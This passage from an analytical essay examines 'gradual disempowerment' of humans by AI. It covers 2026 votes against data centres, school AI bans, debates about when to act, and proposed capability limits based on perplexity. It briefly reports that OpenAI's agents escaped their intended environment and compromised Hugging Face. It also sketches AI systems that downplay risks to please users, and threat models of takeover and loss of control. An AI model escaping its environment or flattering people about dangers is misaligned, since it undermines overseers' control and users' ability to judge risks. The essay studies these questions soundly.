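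Jedlička suggests that today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled, and cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. But Jedlička also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order.

### What people objected to in 2026

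By the end of 2026, resistance to AI was easy to find in the United States. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

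The votes show that people can organise against the AI industry and win. But Capital B found that opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution, which are effects they can see where they live. If developers paid for their own power, used less water and polluted less, some of the opposition might disappear while AI continued to take over human work.

School bans bear more directly on the concern about dependence. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced restrictions. New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Education Week, September 2026). Whatever the districts' reasons, such bans could help children learn to work without AI. They also show that institutions can refuse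 a step toward greater reliance on AI. Refusing is probably easier for a school district than for a trading firm, because a district doesn't immediately lose its pupils if a neighboring district adopts AI.

AP-NORC (October 2026), a polling centre, titled its report on US opinion *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, which suggests that the public has noticed something. But people could give that answer because they worry about jobs, fake videos or their children's homework, so it doesn't show how many worry about humans losing influence. In the same report, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. Some people may want AI to slow down and still let it help them decide how to vote.

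AI leaders, at least, argued openly about how much influence humans should keep. Axios (November 2026), in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued for keeping humans in charge. Newsweek (November 2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

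This dispute shows that the subject has reached the public, but gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone deciding to let AI govern. A city might use AI to summarise complaints, then to rank them, and then to decide which ones deserve an inspection. People who would vote against government by AI might accept all three uses, even though together they determine whose problems the city deals with.

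Defenders of the gradual account can therefore accept that the public is alarmed. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that people will lose the means to resist, and Christiano expects popular discontent without agreement on what has gone wrong. People can be aware of a problem without directing their efforts well. For example, a town could vote down a data centre to protect its water, and a month later its council could start using AI hosted in another state to decide which residents get housing. The people who campaigned against the data centre might never hear about the council's use of AI.

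## Would noticing be enough? Acting without a crisis

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that a slow decline gives people time to respond if they notice they are losing influence. An AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup may be too late to stop by the time it becomes apparent, and whoever is behind it will fight any resistance, so society has to prepare for those dangers early. Gradual disempowerment would give people years to watch it, learn how it works and use powerful AI against it. If everyone were about to lose everything, they would also have a strong reason to act. Davidson concluded in August 2025 that much of the work on gradual disempowerment could wait.

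One online commenter made a similar case by imagining a small group in 1990 that foresees the fake news of 2020 and has $100 million a year to prevent it. The group might not achieve much, given that people in 2020 couldn't fix the problem either. But the example also counts against Davidson, because people in 2020 couldn't fix the problem even though they could see fake news all around them.

Waiting works only if people keep the means to respond while they learn. Kulveit and colleagues expect those means to weaken as institutions stop needing people. Suppose people's understanding grows by the same amount at each step, their influence falls by 4% a step as in the earlier example, and their chance of success is proportional to the product of the two. The chance peaks at steps 24 and 25, when people hold about 37% of influence. After that, the influence they lose by waiting outweighs what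 they learn. On these invented numbers, Davidson is right that people shouldn't act on the first day, but they also shouldn't wait until they are sure. If they could learn nearly everything useful in ten steps, they should act at about the tenth.

Understanding might not grow so steadily. In Davidson's own best case for the danger, people come to prefer AI systems that play it down. Some companies still sell more truthful AI, but most people deny that it is more truthful and treat its warnings as attacks on their status. Rigorous studies of the popular systems change few minds, partly because those systems are accurate about anything users can check. Developers do less research into what people are losing, since the results would make them look bad. (Sharma and colleagues' finding that users often rated potentially disempowering conversations highly gives this some support, at least for individuals.)

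Davidson found this story more convincing than expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would want honest answers themselves, and could run truthful models internally even if customers preferred flattery.

### Leaders with honest advisers

In a 2025 online debate about the paper, critics argued that honest AI advice would largely solve the problem. They assumed cheap single-single alignment, meaning that one AI system reliably does what one person or principal intends. A company director could then ask an AI whether a planned reorganisation would cost her control of the company. If the answer was yes, she would vote against the plan. Her own interest in staying powerful would be enough, without her having to care about humanity or coordinate with anyone. Shareholders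 and ministers could do the same.

The paper's authors replied that even powerful people often serve an institution more than they direct it, so the institution's AI may not answer to them. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a lot of control over customs duties and could spend the revenue. The authority still collects in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what happens to the revenue. Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state in general, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the republic would be turning into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist.

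A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what had happened to these kings. If AI displaced human leaders in a similar way, there would be open conflicts and so obvious moments to intervene. I think this is a serious problem for the analogy, but not for the broader point that someone can keep an office after losing its power.

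Another reply was that stopping to take advice is uncompetitive. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that gives its managers days to think will lose to one that doesn't. The critics answered that the director doesn't need to attend the meetings. She could let AI make every business decision and only occasionally ask whether she still controls the profits. That deals with speed, but still assumes the AI works for her and not for the company.

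The last reply was that safety might be a lasting disadvantage. For example, two groups might compete for power, with one telling its AI to make the group as powerful as possible and the other adding that its human members must stay in charge. One defender of the paper expected the first group to win and its humans to lose control. The critics thought the second group might be set back only once, for example by delaying a month to align its AI properly, and could then compete on equal terms.

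If both groups started with equal resources, a one-off loss of a tenth would leave the cautious group with 47% of the total, and it would keep that share if both then grew at the same rate. But if the reckless group grew by 50% a year and the cautious group by 40%, the cautious share would fall to about a third after ten years and 11% after thirty. The cautious group's growth could stay slower if every new AI system needed expensive checks. Even a perfectly aligned system would need them, since nobody could safely rely on it without evidence. The cautious group would still be far richer than when it started, so its disempowerment would be relative, unless the reckless group used its larger share to take the rest.

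### Power in a few hands

The critics were still worried, because they expected power to concentrate in a few humans who own the AI or control the governments that use it. Davidson guesses that total human disempowerment despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The argument for this is that a few dozen people might control the leading states and AI companies. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and honest AI could warn them that they were about to lose everything.

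The same could apply to income. Davidson argues that if AI earns no wages, the money goes to the people who own the capital. Kulveit replied that owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Another reply was that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025. Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone a share of the proceeds to invest and let them spend only the returns. This income wouldn't depend on a new political decision every year, though a government could still repeal the law.

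Concentrated power would not necessarily kill anyone. One critic estimated that feeding everyone would cost around 1% of world output, and expected that share to fall as AI made the economy larger. A defender answered that people want to live comfortably, not just eat, and that investors would prefer companies that didn't pay for this.

Whether people lose power to AI or to a few owners of AI may make little difference to most of them, but it matters a great deal for the remedy. An honest adviser protects the director's position because she still has one. It could tell a dismissed clerk exactly how he lost his influence, but that wouldn't give him a way to get it back. And if the director gains from the clerk's loss, her adviser has no reason to talk her out of it.

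Giving everyone an honest AI representative might help, but the paper's defenders doubt that it would be enough. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The weaker states might also refuse any deal too complicated for them to trust. Much of the debate depends on whether cooperation gets easier when everyone becomes smarter together, which is an open question.

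### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Kulveit and colleagues discuss a story by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which people cannot agree when to slow down. Companies automate their management, then nearly everything else, and trade more and more with one another. This "production web" supplies cheap goods, and living standards rise. It gradually starts to use resources that people need, but nobody can easily tell when it stops being helpful. By the time everyone agrees that it is harmful, they depend on it for basic necessities, so shutting it down would be a disaster.

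Experiments on climate cooperation suggest why agreement is harder when people don't know exactly where the danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put players in groups of ten and gave each player 20 chips to keep or contribute. Half of the chips cost 10 cents each to contribute, and half cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every player 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.

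With the line at exactly 150, cooperation makes sense for a selfish player. If everyone is contributing 15 chips, a player who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents but loses €15. In another version, the line could fall anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it. With the usual 5 cents, that player gets back 20 cents on a €1 chip. The group gains €2 from each chip, so it would do best if everyone contributed everything, but each player does better by letting others contribute.

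The players behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Groups usually avoided the loss when they knew where the line was, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't. Uncertainty about the size of the loss harmed cooperation far less. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that players could often cooperate if the range of possible lines was narrow enough.

The comparison with AI is loose. The players knew that a threshold existed, they all faced the same loss, and none of them could gain power by crossing it. Gradual disempowerment may be a long decline with no threshold, and some companies and politicians would benefit during it. The players also kept the same ability to contribute throughout the game, whereas people who wait to respond to AI might lose some of theirs.

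### Choosing a line in advance

If there is no natural point at which to intervene, people could agree in advance on a trigger threshold, a measured level at which a set response begins. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. For culture, they would track AI's part in creating and selecting what people consume. For politics, they would track its role in lawmaking, courts and security, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. They leave open whether anyone can identify the point at which human influence becomes critically weak.

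In the earlier example, a trigger at a human share of 70% would go off at step 9, eight steps before people lost their majority. At one step a year, a government that needed three years to pass a law would finish with five years to spare. At three steps a year, it would finish four months too late.

Measurement errors would also shorten the time left to act. If the official figure overstated the human share by ten points, the trigger would go off at step 13, leaving four steps. Companies could deliberately inflate the figure by paying someone to sign whatever the AI decided, so that the decision counted as human. A useful measure would have to record how often people changed or rejected the AI's proposals, and even that could mislead if the AI learned to propose only what people would accept.

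An agreed trigger would also need enforcement. In the experiments, a group that fell short of 150 chips lost its money automatically, but a country that ignored a 70% trigger would face no consequences unless other countries punished it, and they might be tempted to ignore the trigger too. The responses that Kulveit and colleagues discuss include mandatory human oversight, limits on what AI may own and taxes on AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Their account of competition suggests why, since the more useful AI becomes, the more a country gives up by restricting it.

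Still, a stopgap could help if people used the time to write lasting protections into law. Jedlička expects opponents of automation to mobilise, and a trigger could also give them something specific to demand.

### The limits that OpenAI proposed

AI companies have started to discuss their own trigger for slowing down. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The month before, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models in response. The incident was something of a warning shot about AI that disobeys, but a ministry that slowly stopped needing its staff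 would produce no such incident.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who signed the essay, argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Their argument is close to the concern about gradual disempowerment.

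Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a shared measure of capability. It reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely next words or word fragments. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so labs would limit capability by agreeing not to go below a set perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes one reaction that this is better than limiting computing power, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

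Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He considers the measure excellent for research but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so a lab could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put more effort into that stage.

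Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap could slow progress, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading labs, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov treats this as an upper limit on the slowdown and isn't sure that the result applies to the leading labs at all.

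A perfect measure of capability would not measure human influence. A company could spend ten years replacing staff with the same AI model, and the model's capability wouldn't change. A lab could build a far more capable model and never release it, which would cross a capability limit even though no clerk would lose a job. A strict limit could help indirectly if it kept AI below the level needed to replace soldiers and officials, because governments would then still need people.

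But the conditions for raising the cap could work against this. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, labs would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. That is a sensible precaution against AI that might turn on people, but employers would be most willing to replace their staff with AI they could understand and monitor. Each milestone that made a takeover less likely could therefore also make gradual disempowerment easier, unless governments also set a limit based on how much influence people still had.
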